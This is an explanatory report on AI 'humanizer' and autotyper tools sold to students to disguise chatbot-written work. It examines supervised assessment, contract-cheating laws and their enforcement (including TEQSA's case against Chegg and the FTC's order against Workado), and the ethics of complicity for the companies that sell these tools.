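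In November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), England's higher education regulator, said it expects secure assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Its director of strategy, Josh Fleming, and Kathryn Harrison-Graves of Advance HE listed exams, presentations, performances and practical tests as suitable forms, but cautioned that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that universities that fall short could face sanctions. Staff and students who took part in the research had asked for more clarity about how the existing conditions apply to AI, and the OfS published a practice guide in response, as its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026)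 explains.

TEQSA leaves the rules on AI to individual institutions. Its *Student academic misconduct* tells students that many institutions are open to AI in assessments and that they should check their own institution's policy. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* found in 2026 that most Australian universities have a policy on generative AI but many have yet to put it fully into practice.

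In 2024 the think tank Policy Exchange sent freedom-of-information requests to 120 British universities and found that 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted. Only 10% of institutions supervised all of these exams online, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. Unsupervised remote exams probably combine the disadvantages of supervised exams and open assessment, because they put students under time pressure and let them consult a chatbot throughout. Policy Exchange wanted universities to abolish them immediately.

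### Large classes, online courses and disabled students

Supervision is hardest to provide where a university has many students and few staff. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 300 students takes 75 hours, or 150 hours of staff time with two examiners. Universities could instead question a random tenth of the students, which would take one examiner seven and a half hours per assignment. A student who had a chatbot write eight essays in a year would then have about a 57% chance of having to explain at least one of them. That is a far better chance of catching the student than a detector offers against a good humanizer, and it doesn't depend on the student's writing style. The interviews would have to take place soon after submission.

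Written exams raise more practical problems. At Stanford, instructors asked where they would find big enough rooms, and the university is considering holding some large exams in the evening. Poehlmann, who teaches very large courses, called the change "a huge ask on faculty". In Stoner's course, the online exam software failed for one student, Supriya Patel, who had to write her essay answers by hand. She said the software had worked for most of her classmates.

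Online courses have the fewest options. Instructors at Washington State said that some programmes, especially online and writing-heavy ones, can't simply move their assessment into a classroom. Stanford suggests that a national testing association could supervise off-campus students, which is feasible for a few people but expensive for a whole degree. Unisa, a South African university that teaches mainly at a distance, has kept a mixture of technology, training and human review. Its academics must check the software's output before referring a case to a committee, which then checks the report again. This takes longer than working without a detector, but a university that rarely sees its students has more reason to keep one.

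Many disabled students need extra time, a separate room or a computer for exams, so a university that relies more on exams has to provide these more often. Stanford sends students with approved accommodations to a central testing centre, and Poehlmann told the Faculty Senate that the centre badly needs to expand. Fleming and Harrison-Graves also found that AI tools remove barriers for some disabled students and some whose first language isn't English. An AI-free exam takes that help away unless the university allows the tools as an accommodation.

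A supervised exam protects students like Orion Newby at Adelphi from suspicion over an unusual writing style, because the university knows who wrote the answers.

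## Whether existing law forbids selling humanizers

Universities can discipline students who use humanizers, but they have no power over the companies that sell them. Governments do, and Ireland, Australia, England and 17 American states have passed laws against contract cheating. The laws target essay mills, and those compared here all predate ChatGPT, but some are worded so broadly that they may also cover software that rewrites an essay. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, by Gaumann and Veale, is the most detailed comparison of these laws.

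Sellers of humanizers face the greatest legal risk in England and Australia, because prosecutors there don't have to prove that the seller knew a student was cheating. Elsewhere, liability depends largely on what the seller knew or intended.

### Whether rewording counts as doing the work

In England, the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence for a business to complete all or part of a student's assignment in such a way that it "could not reasonably be considered to have been completed personally by the student". Completing an assignment includes giving the student material that they could use in it, if the seller prepared the material for that assignment or hasn't published it generally.

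Neither this law nor the one in Illinois, where QuillBot was based, mentions tools that fool plagiarism checkers. But Gaumann and Veale argue that under the English Act, rewording an essay can count as completing "part" of it. They reason that students who need to reword a text to get past a checker are unlikely to be doing the work independently.

The argument fits the student with the history essay well. She pastes in 1,500 words from a chatbot and submits the 1,500 reworded words she gets back, so the seller supplied every sentence she hands in. The Act exempts material that is generally available without payment, such as a free study guide. Anyone can use a free humanizer, but the text it returns is made for one user, so the exemption probably doesn't protect the seller.

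The argument is weaker when a student wrote her own essay and humanizes it for fear that a checker will flag it. She did the research, reasoning and first draft herself, so a court might well decide that she completed the essay personally, especially if the tool only swapped some synonyms. If a student's course allows AI polishing, that help counts under the Act as part of completing the work personally. Whether a seller commits an offence could therefore depend on the customer, even when the product is the same.

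The Parliament of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020) defines an academic cheating service as providing work to students, or doing it for them, where that work is, or "could reasonably be regarded as", a substantial part of a task they must do personally. A humanized paragraph might not qualify, but a whole humanized essay probably would. The definition doesn't mention whose ideas the work contains, so the seller could be liable even if the customer drafted the essay herself.

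Maryland's law is wider still. According to Gaumann and Veale, it covers the sale of "any assistance in the preparation, research, or writing of an academic paper", which includes rewording. California's law covers only written material that a student could submit as the assignment, so it would apply to a tool that returns a complete essay but probably not to one that reworks a few sentences.

Ireland has two relevant offences. The first is doing an assignment or sitting an exam in a student's place, which Gaumann and Veale think is aimed at impersonators and probably excludes AI. The second is providing an assignment with the intention of giving the student an unfair advantage. It could apply to a humanizer only if a court accepted that returning a reworded essay counts as providing an assignment.

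### Editors and general chatbots

One objection to reading the law this widely is that it could also cover human editors who reword students' work for money, and general chatbots, which can do everything a humanizer does. Gaumann and Veale conclude that the English and Australian laws could well apply to a general service such as ChatGPT, because neither law requires intent and neither treats a ban on cheating in the company's terms as sufficient protection. Most of the humanizers they examined were wrappers around such models, so it is hard to say why only the wrapper should be illegal.

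Courts may be reluctant to read the law in a way that treats the companies behind ChatGPT and Google's chatbots as criminals. They could narrow the law by deciding that "completing" an assignment means supplying its content, not rewording text the student already has. That would protect editors and humanizers but not chatbots, which supply content.

Editors have some protection under the wider reading too. English law allows help that the student's assignment permits, so how much an editor can do depends largely on the university's rules. IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services*, a notice from the Australian institute for editors, advises members to know the new law, the university's policy on editing and the institute's guidelines for theses. An editor who follows a published policy can cite it in answer to any accusation. Humanizer companies have no such defence, because universities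 are unlikely to publish a policy that allows students to disguise AI text.

Before the Australian law passed, student groups worried that it was too broad. CAPA (2019), which represents postgraduates, supported action against commercial cheating providers but asked Parliament to narrow the draft. *Identifying, avoiding and reporting illegal cheating services*, published by the regulator, TEQSA, tells students to avoid any service that promises to "help write or improve" an essay for money. This would include most proofreaders and Grammarly's paid plan, but it is safety advice and doesn't define the offence.

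### What the seller has to know

An English prosecutor doesn't have to show that the seller knew anything about the customer. But the seller has a defence if it can prove that it was unaware of at least one of three facts listed in the Act and couldn't have discovered that fact with reasonable diligence. The facts are that the student might use the text in her assignment, that she had to complete the assignment personally, and that the rules didn't permit the help.

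Phrasly published a guide called "How to Bypass Turnitin". Universities are the main users of Turnitin, so a company that publishes such a guide could hardly claim not to know that students might submit its text. Its best defence is that it couldn't know what help was allowed, because the rules vary so much. But it could ask customers for the rules before accepting their text, and it would struggle to name a course that lets students hide their use of AI. Grammarly would have a stronger defence, because many courses let students use it to improve their wording.

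A disclaimer alone isn't enough to protect a company. Gaumann and Veale cite a 2017 study that found disclaimers on all 26 of the essay-mill sites it examined. Under the English Act, a standard written term is not sufficient evidence "of itself", whether it states that the student won't use the material, that the student doesn't have to do the work personally or that the help is permitted. This is reasonable, because a company puts the same term in every contract whatever the customer intends. A disclaimer could still support other evidence, such as a record of customers the company had turned away. But a warning about cheating, like Grammarly's, might be used against a company as evidence that it knows some customers use the tool to cheat.

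Australia's criminal offence applies to anyone who provides a cheating service for a commercial purpose. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the customer was a student, or knew that she had to do the work herself. The prosecutor also doesn't have to identify a particular student, which matters for a website where customers paste in text anonymously. The English offence of providing a service has no such rule, so a prosecutor there would probably need to find a real student and assignment.

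The American laws depend more on the seller's state of mind. In Maryland, the seller must know that the buyer intends to submit the paper substantially unchanged, and a company that sells entirely through automated software rarely knows that about a buyer. In California, it is enough that the seller should reasonably have known the material was for academic credit, so the company's own adverts could be used to prove the case.

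Gaumann and Veale suggest that price matters for laws of this kind. A customer who pays hundreds of pounds for an essay presumably means to hand it in, while someone who pays very little for an AI essay might only want to learn from it. This defence is reasonable for a chatbot company but weak for a humanizer company, since a person who only wants to learn has no reason to hide where the text came from.

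Laws that require intent best distinguish a company like Phrasly from one like OpenAI, but they are hard to enforce. New Zealand's law requires an intention to give the student an unfair advantage, and it seems to have led to only one set of proceedings, in 2014. The English Act has no intent requirement, partly because intent is hard to prove. Ireland's offence of providing an assignment, modelled on New Zealand's, has the same weakness, although an advert that promises to beat a detector would be unusually good evidence of intent.

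### Free tools and foreign sellers

Some of these laws may also cover free humanizers. The English Act applies to anyone "acting in the course of business", whether or not the student pays. Grammarly and Originality.ai offer free humanizers as part of a business, so they would probably meet this test. In Australia, anyone who provides a cheating service for free can still face a civil penalty. The criminal offence requires a commercial purpose, but it might also apply, because that includes any purpose related to financial gain and a free humanizer can bring in customers for a paid product. Maryland's law covers only sales and offers to sell. California's is less clear, because Gaumann and Veale describe it in one place as covering material prepared for compensation and in another as having no commercial requirement.

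Foreign sellers are a bigger problem, at least for England. An offence under the English Act must take place in England or Wales and concern a student at an English institution. Gaumann and Veale argue that Phrasly, a Delaware company, came within English law by advertising in the United Kingdom, but they also say the Act doesn't really deal with foreign providers. Both can be true because a court can have jurisdiction over a company but no practical way to make it pay a fine.

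Australia's law applies directly to foreign sellers. When the regulator, TEQSA, blocks a website, visitors see its notice *Protect yourself from illegal commercial cheating services*, which states that it is an offence for a person to provide or advertise such a service "whether that person is in Australia or elsewhere".

### Adverts

It may be easier to prosecute a humanizer company for its adverts than for its software. In England, it is an offence to advertise a relevant service to students, even if other people also see the advert. A prosecutor doesn't need to find a student who used the service, and the Act's defence for sellers who couldn't have known the facts doesn't apply to advertising. The prosecutor would still have to show that the advert offers to complete students' assignments. An advert that says "Bypass AI Detectors" and mentions essays would be much better evidence of this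 than one that only promises clearer writing.

Veale wants universities to focus on the platforms that carry the adverts. In Times Higher Education's *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans* (2023), he said that TikTok and Meta become criminally liable if they refuse to remove an illegal advert that someone has reported. He suggested that universities pool their resources or appoint one body to find and report adverts.

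His claim fits Australian law better than English law. The Australian offence applies to anyone who "publishes or broadcasts" an advert for a cheating service, which describes what a platform does. Under the English Act, a person advertises "if, and only if" they arrange an advert presenting themselves as able to provide the service or to arrange for someone else to provide it, which describes the seller. A platform could perhaps be guilty of helping the seller commit the offence, but that would be harder to prove.

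Reporting adverts still takes little effort, and platforms may remove them without a legal fight. Since 2018, the Quality Assurance Agency has pressed Facebook, YouTube and Google to ban essay mills, and it has persuaded PayPal to plan to remove them. Humanizer companies depend on the same platforms and payment services.

| Law | Is rewording a whole essay covered? | What the seller must know or intend | Free tools | Adverts |
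|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Probably, unless the essay still counts as the student's own | Nothing, but a seller who couldn't have known has a defence | Covered if a business provides them | Offence |
| Australia | Probably | No need to know that the customer is a student or must do the work herself | At least a civil penalty | Offence |
| Ireland | Possibly, as providing an assignment | Intention to give an unfair advantage | Covered | Offence |
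| Maryland | Yes, as help with writing | Knowledge that the buyer will submit the paper largely unchanged | Probably not covered | Offers for sale covered |
| California | Yes, if the student could submit the result | That it was for academic credit, or good reason to know this | Unclear | Covers statements meant to win customers |

### Blocked websites and the case against Chegg

Australia has done far more than the other countries to enforce its law. The government gave TEQSA a budget for enforcement, including A$660,000 in ongoing annual funding. In 2021 the regulator asked the Federal Court to make internet providers block two sites, assignmenthelp4you.com and assignmenthelp2u.com. A seller can get around a block by moving to a new address, which is why barnoldlaw's *Cheating Sites* (2021), a legal blog post on the judgment, has the heading "Whack a mole?". TEQSA then agreed with the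 main internet providers on procedures for blocking sites without going to court, which made the process much faster.

By May 2025 the total had reached 475 sites, according to TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*. The regulator says the blocked services let students pay someone to complete their assessments, which sounds like essay mills and doesn't establish whether the list includes any humanizers. TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026), issued in February, warns universities about sellers who approach students on campus and blackmail former customers into recruiting others, but the alert doesn't mention AI.

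TEQSA could probably use the same procedure to block a website that only humanizes essays. It could hardly block Grammarly or QuillBot, which many people use for ordinary writing, because the Federal Court can consider whether a block is proportionate and how it would affect other people. A student whose humanizer was blocked could switch to one of these larger services.

The first court ruling against a company under the Australian law came on 27 March 2026, when the Federal Court penalised Chegg, an American study-help company. *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026) describes a subscription service that let students post questions for experts hired by a Chegg subsidiary in India to answer. Chegg admitted three breaches between November 2021 and May 2022, all involving students at Monash University in Melbourne. In one, a student uploaded an engineering assignment,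 received a handwritten answer within about a day and later submitted work with the same errors. In another, a student posted screenshots of an exam on the day she had to complete it.

Chegg had taken formal steps to prevent this. Its terms of use banned students from submitting its answers as their own, it reminded them of its honour code every time they posted a question, and it trained its experts to look out for words like "exam" and "quiz". It still had to pay a penalty of A$500,000 and A$150,000 in costs. The maximum penalty for a company at the time was A$555,000 for each breach, so Chegg's penalty was less than a third of what the court could have imposed.

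The Chegg case matters to humanizer sellers because it shows that the Australian law can apply to an American company, and that a company's own rules against cheating don't protect it if its service does the work anyway. But Chegg's experts answered assessment questions from scratch, while a humanizer rewrites text that the customer already has. Chegg also agreed the facts and the penalty with TEQSA before the hearing. The judge still had to be satisfied that the agreement was accurate and the penalty appropriate, but nobody argued for a narrower reading of the law. A humanizer company that contested a case could argue that rewording text isn't providing work.

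There has been much less enforcement in England. Gaumann and Veale, who searched in the autumn of 2023, found that the Crown Prosecution Service had taken no action under the Act since it came into force in June 2022. They regard the law as mostly symbolic. The police and prosecutors are responsible for enforcing it, and they have many more urgent crimes to deal with, whereas TEQSA exists to oversee higher education. An English regulator with similar powers and budget would probably make more difference than a new offence that named humanizers.

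### Whether "undetectable" is a lawful promise

Regulators can also act against sellers under consumer law, whether or not the customer cheated. If a company claims that its humanizer beats detectors, regulators can ask for evidence. The FTC, the US federal consumer-protection agency, has already done this to a company selling an AI detector.

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. The agency said the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing.

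The FTC made the order final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC over four years. The announced terms include no fine, but each later breach of the order could cost the company up to $53,088.

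Most humanizer guarantees would do badly under this standard. "Undetectable" is an absolute claim, so one detector that regularly catches the tool's output makes it false. Undetectable AI's output got past both detectors almost every time in the Notre Dame test, but most of the verdicts in the October leaderboard data identified it as AI-written. Because the evidence has to support the claim when the company makes it, a seller would need to retest whenever a major detector changed.

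A promise to beat Turnitin is even harder to support. Turnitin licenses its software to institutions, so a humanizer company would have to explain how it ran the tests. A good score on the company's own detector wouldn't show what Turnitin would do, and a refund offer doesn't prove anything about how well the product works. The FTC complained that Workado trained its model on one kind of writing and sold it for all kinds. The same complaint could apply to a humanizer company, for example one that developed its tool on blog posts and sold it to students.

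Sellers who make careful claims face less legal risk. Originality.ai's claim that its tool gets past "some" detectors is easy to support, though "most" would need evidence. Grammarly doesn't promise to beat detectors. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, says that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The Workado order is a settlement that binds only Workado, so the FTC would have to bring a separate case against a humanizer company.

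The main weakness of this approach is that it punishes sellers whose humanizers fail. A company with good evidence that its tool beats detectors could advertise that without breaking the rule on evidence. Students who are caught are also unlikely to complain, since they would have to explain why they bought the tool. The FTC could act without a student's complaint, but it would in effect be protecting customers' right to a humanizer that works.

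Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has applied a different test to essay mills. In 2019 it investigated adverts for misleading students into thinking they could submit bought work as their own without risk, and in February 2023 it challenged the essay mill BrilliantMinds on similar grounds. By that test, an advert for a humanizer could be misleading because it hides the risk of a misconduct hearing, even if the tool works and detectors rarely catch its text. The authority's rulings usually carry no fine and only stop the advert from appearing again in the same form, so a seller could reword it and continue advertising.

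## The ethics of selling humanizers

How far laws on contract cheating apply to humanizers depends on the wording of each statute, but selling a humanizer can be wrong even where it is legal. The moral question is whether a company should sell students a way to hide where their text came from when it has good reason to expect that many of them will use it to cheat.

### The case against the sellers

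The argument against selling humanizers to students has four premises:

1. At universities, people use humanizers mainly to deceive instructors about who or what wrote their work.
2. The sellers know this and profit from it.
3. The deception harms honest students, employers and the buyer's own learning.
4. It is wrong to knowingly sell a product whose main use is harmful deception, unless its honest uses are valuable enough to make up for the harm.

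If all four are true, selling humanizers to students is wrong, so a defender has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise is plausible but has not been measured, because researchers do not seem to have done a large survey of what students put into these tools. A company with a detector and a humanizer on the same site could find out by checking how much of its customers' text scores as AI-written before it is rewritten. No seller seems to have published that figure, although a company whose customers were mostly honest writers would have an obvious reason to advertise it.

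There is better evidence for the second premise. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* reports that Turnitin keeps a list of 150 tools that adjust text to avoid being flagged as AI-written. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, said the companies' "sole goal is to really help students cheat". Turnitin sells the software these tools are meant to beat, so the sellers' own words are stronger evidence. Product Hunt's *Jozef Gherman*, a profile of the founder of StealthGPT, lists a tutor and an essay writer among the product's features and promises that users can "evade AI detection confidently". Undetectable AI's *About Undetectable* says the founders wanted to help people use AI in "everyday work and school tasks". Companies that advertise to students in these terms can't plausibly say they don't know that some of them are cheating.

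Honest students lose out because they compete for marks with people who did less work, and because instructors become more suspicious of everyone. Employers lose some of the information that a degree should give them. If 20 of every 100 graduates with top marks had a chatbot do most of their coursework, an employer who hires on marks alone will choose one of them about a fifth of the time. The employer can't tell the other 80 from these 20, and so will trust their degrees less too.

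The best-studied harm is to the buyer's own learning, although the clearest experiment involved mathematics, not essays. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in PNAS in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised problems in class and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than the third group but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils with the hints did 127% better in practice than the third group and about as well on the exam.

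The experiment supports a limited form of the learning premise. Getting answers from a chatbot can leave students knowing less, but AI help that makes them do the thinking doesn't seem to. The study covered a few class sessions in one subject, and writing an essay uses different skills. Its results fit with Serrano's in-person test at Brown, where about half of his students' apparent knowledge disappeared without AI. They also fit with studies that found people who rely on AI can fail to build new skills or lose old ones, as reported in The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

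A defender could reply that the chatbot does this damage before the humanizer is involved, which is true of any single essay. But HEPI's survey suggests that fear of getting caught keeps some students from handing the work to a chatbot. A product advertised as removing that risk probably leads some of them to skip work they would otherwise have done. By contrast, a student who wrote her own essay and humanized it out of fear has already learned what she could from writing it.

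### The sellers' defences

Sellers' best defence is that they protect honest writers. A promotional article for Undetectable AI on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, warns that false positives can harm academic integrity and professional reputations. Brittany Carr, a distance student at Liberty University in Virginia, fits this defence well. NBC News reports that she failed three assignments after a detector flagged them. She showed her professors her revision history, including a first draft handwritten in a notebook, but her school still told her to take a class on writing with integrity and sign an apology for using AI.

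Carr then ran everything she wrote through Grammarly's detector and changed each highlighted section until the detector classified the whole text as human-written. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors", she said. She left the university after the semester. She was doing by hand what a humanizer does automatically, and it is hard to see what she did wrong. Her case shows that the usual advice to keep drafts doesn't help when a university won't give them proper weight. A company that sold a humanizer only to students in her position would be doing little wrong.

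Sellers offer the same product to everyone, and it protects honest writers badly. In the Notre Dame test, humanizing older human-written abstracts didn't make them less likely to be flagged. Humanizing also leaves a student with an essay that no longer matches the drafts that could help show she wrote it. A company that mainly wanted to protect honest writers would do better to sell them a record of their writing, as Grammarly does with Authorship. Jenny Maxwell, Grammarly's head of education, told NBC News that users had created as many as 5 million Authorship reports in the past year, though they never submit most of them. Many students apparently want proof in case they need it.

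Sellers could also point to students writing in a second language, who benefit more than most from help with phrasing. This is a good defence of grammar checkers and paraphrasers, but the benefit comes from better English, not from hiding anything. Evading a detector can even make the English worse. Aldan Creo, a Spanish graduate student at the University of California San Diego, told NBC News that he sometimes leaves words misspelled or uses Spanish sentence structures to avoid another accusation. Moorhouse and Jia have seen students share prompts that tell a chatbot to add grammatical mistakes. If a course allows students to polish their English with AI, briefly disclosing that they did so serves them better than hiding it.

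Another defence is that a humanizer is a neutral tool with many uses. Rewording text does have many honest uses, but evading detection has far fewer, and sellers tend to defend evasion by pointing to the uses of rewording. An article about Undetectable AI in VentureBeat opens with the stilted emails that chatbots write. Rewording such an email is harmless because the recipient rarely cares who drafted it, but the sender doesn't need to get past a detector either. Christian Perry, the company's chief executive, told Sramana Mitra in an interview that Google had said it would penalise websites with too much AI content, that social media platforms had limited it, and that email providers had begun treating it as a sign of spam. In each of these cases, the humanizer helps AI text get past someone who is trying to filter it out.

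Sellers can also argue that students are adults and should decide for themselves what to learn. This partly answers the claim that humanizers harm their buyers, but not the claim that they harm classmates and employers, who had no say. Buyers may also be poorly informed, since the pupils in Bastani's experiment who learned less from the ordinary chatbot didn't realise it. Some customers aren't adults, either. The Star reports that videos promoting humanizers and autotypers target high school students as well as college students.

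The last defence is that everyone will soon write with AI, so there is nothing wrong with starting now. Maxwell has urged educators to accept that people will produce most future writing in partnership with AI. She may well be right, which is a good reason to change assignments, but not to disguise how a student did one under the current rules. Pupils use calculators openly, and teachers decide which tests allow them. If universities come to accept AI-written prose, students will have no reason to pay to hide it, so the future that sellers predict would remove the need for their product.

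### The honest uses of each product

These defences apply to some products much better than others. Paraphrasers and grammar tools have obvious honest uses, and so does a humanizer that only makes stiff prose more natural. A humanizer marketed for beating detectors has one significant honest use, protecting people like Carr, and it does this poorly.

Autotypers are the hardest to defend. Dripwriter advertises "believable typos and fixes", and Duey.ai tells customers that "the document looks like you wrote it". A tool that types text at a steady pace could help someone whose software blocks pasting or who is recording a demonstration, but neither use requires believable typos, whose only purpose is to create a false record of how the document was written.

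The most sympathetic buyer would be a student who drafts on paper, or in a program her instructor didn't expect, and then has to hand in an online document. If she pastes in the finished essay, the document's version history will make her look guilty. An autotyper would give her a history that roughly matches what she did, but it would still be fabricated evidence. If her instructor noticed, she would find it very hard to convince anyone that the essay was hers. Photographs of her paper draft, or the original file, would serve her better and wouldn't deceive anyone.

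The autotyper also harms honest students who never use one. An edit history like the one that cleared William Quarterman is useful only if instructors can assume it is real. Every convincing forgery makes other students' genuine histories easier to dismiss. Even if a few people have an honest reason to fake their revisions, selling the product seems wrong.

At least one person connected to an autotyper seems to have agreed once he looked at it. A New York Times reporter found that the autotyper Typeflo was registered to Daniel Huddleston, a professor at Emory University's medical school. Its TikTok video told students they could watch YouTube and eat a sandwich while it produced their essays. Huddleston said that his teenage son had developed and marketed the app, and that he himself hadn't been fully aware of its social media presence. The app and its accounts then disappeared. But if a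 teenager can build and advertise an autotyper, students will still have alternatives when one seller withdraws.

### Whether it matters that someone else would sell it

This also lets sellers argue that students would cheat anyway. Maxwell makes a mild version of this argument when she says that cheating has always existed. A column in Government Technology goes further and argues that outrage at an app built for cheating misses the point, and that the better question is why cheating is possible at all, given how much people stand to gain from it.

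The defence is partly false as a claim about all cheating, since the risk of getting caught deters some students, but it may be close to true of any single seller. Philosophers who write about complicity, which means responsibility for a part in someone else's wrong, have written a lot about this problem. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk Kutz gave, his main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden. About a thousand planes took part, and just as many people would have died with one fewer, so each crew member could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz replies that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own share changed the outcome.

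Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a villain who collects money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of criminals send small donations that add up to far more than he needs, so no single donation was necessary, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the donors did anything wrong. A humanizer company is in a similar position when it argues that a rival would have made the sale anyway. If that excused one seller, it would excuse all of them, including the rivals.

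### Knowing, intending and contributing

Kutz's principle covers people who intend to take part in a wrong, but it leaves open how to judge a company that merely expects one. *Problematic Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) bases this kind of accountability mainly on a person's intentions, not on their causal contribution. Elsewhere, Kutz asks about a dealer who sells a shotgun to a bank robber without checking the robber's police record, which makes the robbery possible although the dealer never joins it.

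Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, and distinguishes it from cooperating, where each partner shares full responsibility for the wrong. Their 2013 book of the same name illustrates the difference with a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop. She contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. On their account, a person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows or should know both that she is contributing and that the act she is helping is wrong, even if she doesn't want the wrong to happen.

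Lawyers also disagree about whether an accomplice must intend the crime. Bazargan-Forward cites Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1938 that an accomplice must act with the purpose that the crime succeed, and legal scholars who think knowledge is enough. By Hand's standard, a company that only wants subscriptions is not complicit, whatever its customers do. Nearly every humanizer company that sells to students is complicit to some degree by Lepora and Goodin's standard. They add that complicity only gives a person "a case to answer", and that she may have a good answer. Knowledge alone should be enough to require a seller to justify itself, most obviously by pointing to its product's honest uses.

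Lepora and Goodin also grade blame, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* expresses their method as a formula: blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). Responsibility depends on how freely and knowingly the helper acted, badness on how serious the wrong is, and contribution on how central the help was. The table applies the formula to three companies that sell identical software. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

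| Seller | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises clearer writing and knows little about its customers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Advertises clearer writing but knows that most of its customers submit chatbot essays | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Advertises getting past detectors and refunds customers whose text is caught | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

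The third company gets seven times as much blame as the first, although the software does the same thing to the same essay. Its adverts show that it knows what the product is for. Its refund adds to its blame because the company keeps the money only if the disguise works, which gives it the same interest in fooling the instructor as the student has. Its adverts probably also increase its contribution by recruiting students who hadn't thought of disguising anything.

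The formula exaggerates the gap somewhat because its second part ignores how bad the wrong is. Sharing the purpose of a petty fraud would add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder. If shared purpose also counted in proportion to badness, the third company's score would fall to 0.4, still twice the second company's. The second row also matters for established brands, which can't avoid blame by advertising carefully if their own data show what their customers are doing, or by deliberately not looking at the data.

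The benefits of general writing software also count in its favour. In *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, Hajdin (2023) argues that when companies sell ordinary goods to customers who commit atrocities, courts should weigh the harm a sale causes against the social benefits of ordinary trade. Cheating on essays is far less serious, but the same method applies. Grammarly's spelling and grammar help benefits millions of people, and it would be unreasonable to withdraw it because some students cheat. Its humanizer is a separate feature, though, and should be judged by its own benefits. Honest students would lose very little if Grammarly removed it.

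### Sold as cheating or sold as help

George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College in Minnesota, has almost the opposite view of which sellers are worse. He told the New York Times that he finds openly marketed cheating apps "less problematic than the ones marketed as 'help'". He had in mind Grammarly, which he thinks sells itself to students as a benign helper when it is really "a suite of tools that will do everything for you".

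A student who downloads an app that promises to beat Turnitin knows what she is doing, but one who has used Grammarly to correct her spelling since school may move on to its paraphraser, text generator and humanizer without noticing that she has broken a rule. Grammarly's name also reassures instructors, because its parent company, Superhuman, says 3,000 educational institutions use its products. Even students who use Grammarly modestly can get into trouble. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, was put on academic probation in 2023 after being accused of using AI. She told NBC News that she had only used Grammarly's extension to fix spelling and punctuation. Her viral video about it inspired Grammarly to build its Authorship feature.

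Cluely was the most open of the cheating companies. Columbia University suspended Cluely's co-founder, Roy Lee, in March 2025 over his use of AI in job interviews, and the next month he announced $5.3 million in funding for a tool to "cheat on everything". The tool watches the user's screen, listens to the conversation and displays suggested answers that other people on the call can't see, so it isn't a humanizer. *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* (Morris, 2025) quotes the company's manifesto, which told readers to start cheating, "because when everyone does, no one is".

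That slogan is partly right about essays, since nobody would have an unfair advantage if every student had a chatbot write them. But the marks would no longer show what anyone had learned, and a university would have no reason to set the essays. Lee seemed to accept that when he told 404 Media (2025) that in the future he envisioned, "entire school systems will be gone".

In the same interview, Lee denied that the product was really for cheating, comparing it to ChatGPT's voice mode and calling the slogan "a viral hook". *Building Cluely* (Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025), an investor's podcast with Lee, considers whether virality might be "the entire product". The campaign drew attention but few paying customers. When 404 Media wrote about Cluely, the company had 80,000 free accounts and 700 paying customers, less than 1% of its users. Cluely later became a note-taker for business meetings.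 Although its marketing had been open about cheating, Lee admitted in March 2026 that the $7 million annual revenue figure he had given a journalist was false, according to *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026).

Cusack is probably right about the effect on students who don't think of themselves as cheaters. A trusted brand can reach far more of them and confuse them about what counts as cheating. That doesn't make companies that openly sell cheating less blameworthy, because they share the cheating student's aim and tell others to adopt it. Cluely's campaign also made cheating look normal to millions of people who never opened the app, since its launch video had more than 10 million views. Grammarly could largely meet Cusack's objection by dropping the humanizer and putting its warning about cheating where students paste their text. A company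 that markets itself entirely on evasion couldn't make similar changes without giving up its business.

### The conflict of interest

Superhuman's purchase of GPTZero puts a humanizer and two detectors under one owner, but GPTZero already had a conflict of interest. Constantin writes that GPTZero can produce a full paper with citations in seconds, and that the New York Times found a marketer promoting it to students on TikTok through a made-up teaching assistant. Undetectable AI, by contrast, first tried to license its detection technology to schools, but Perry told Mitra that this "didn't scale as we hoped".

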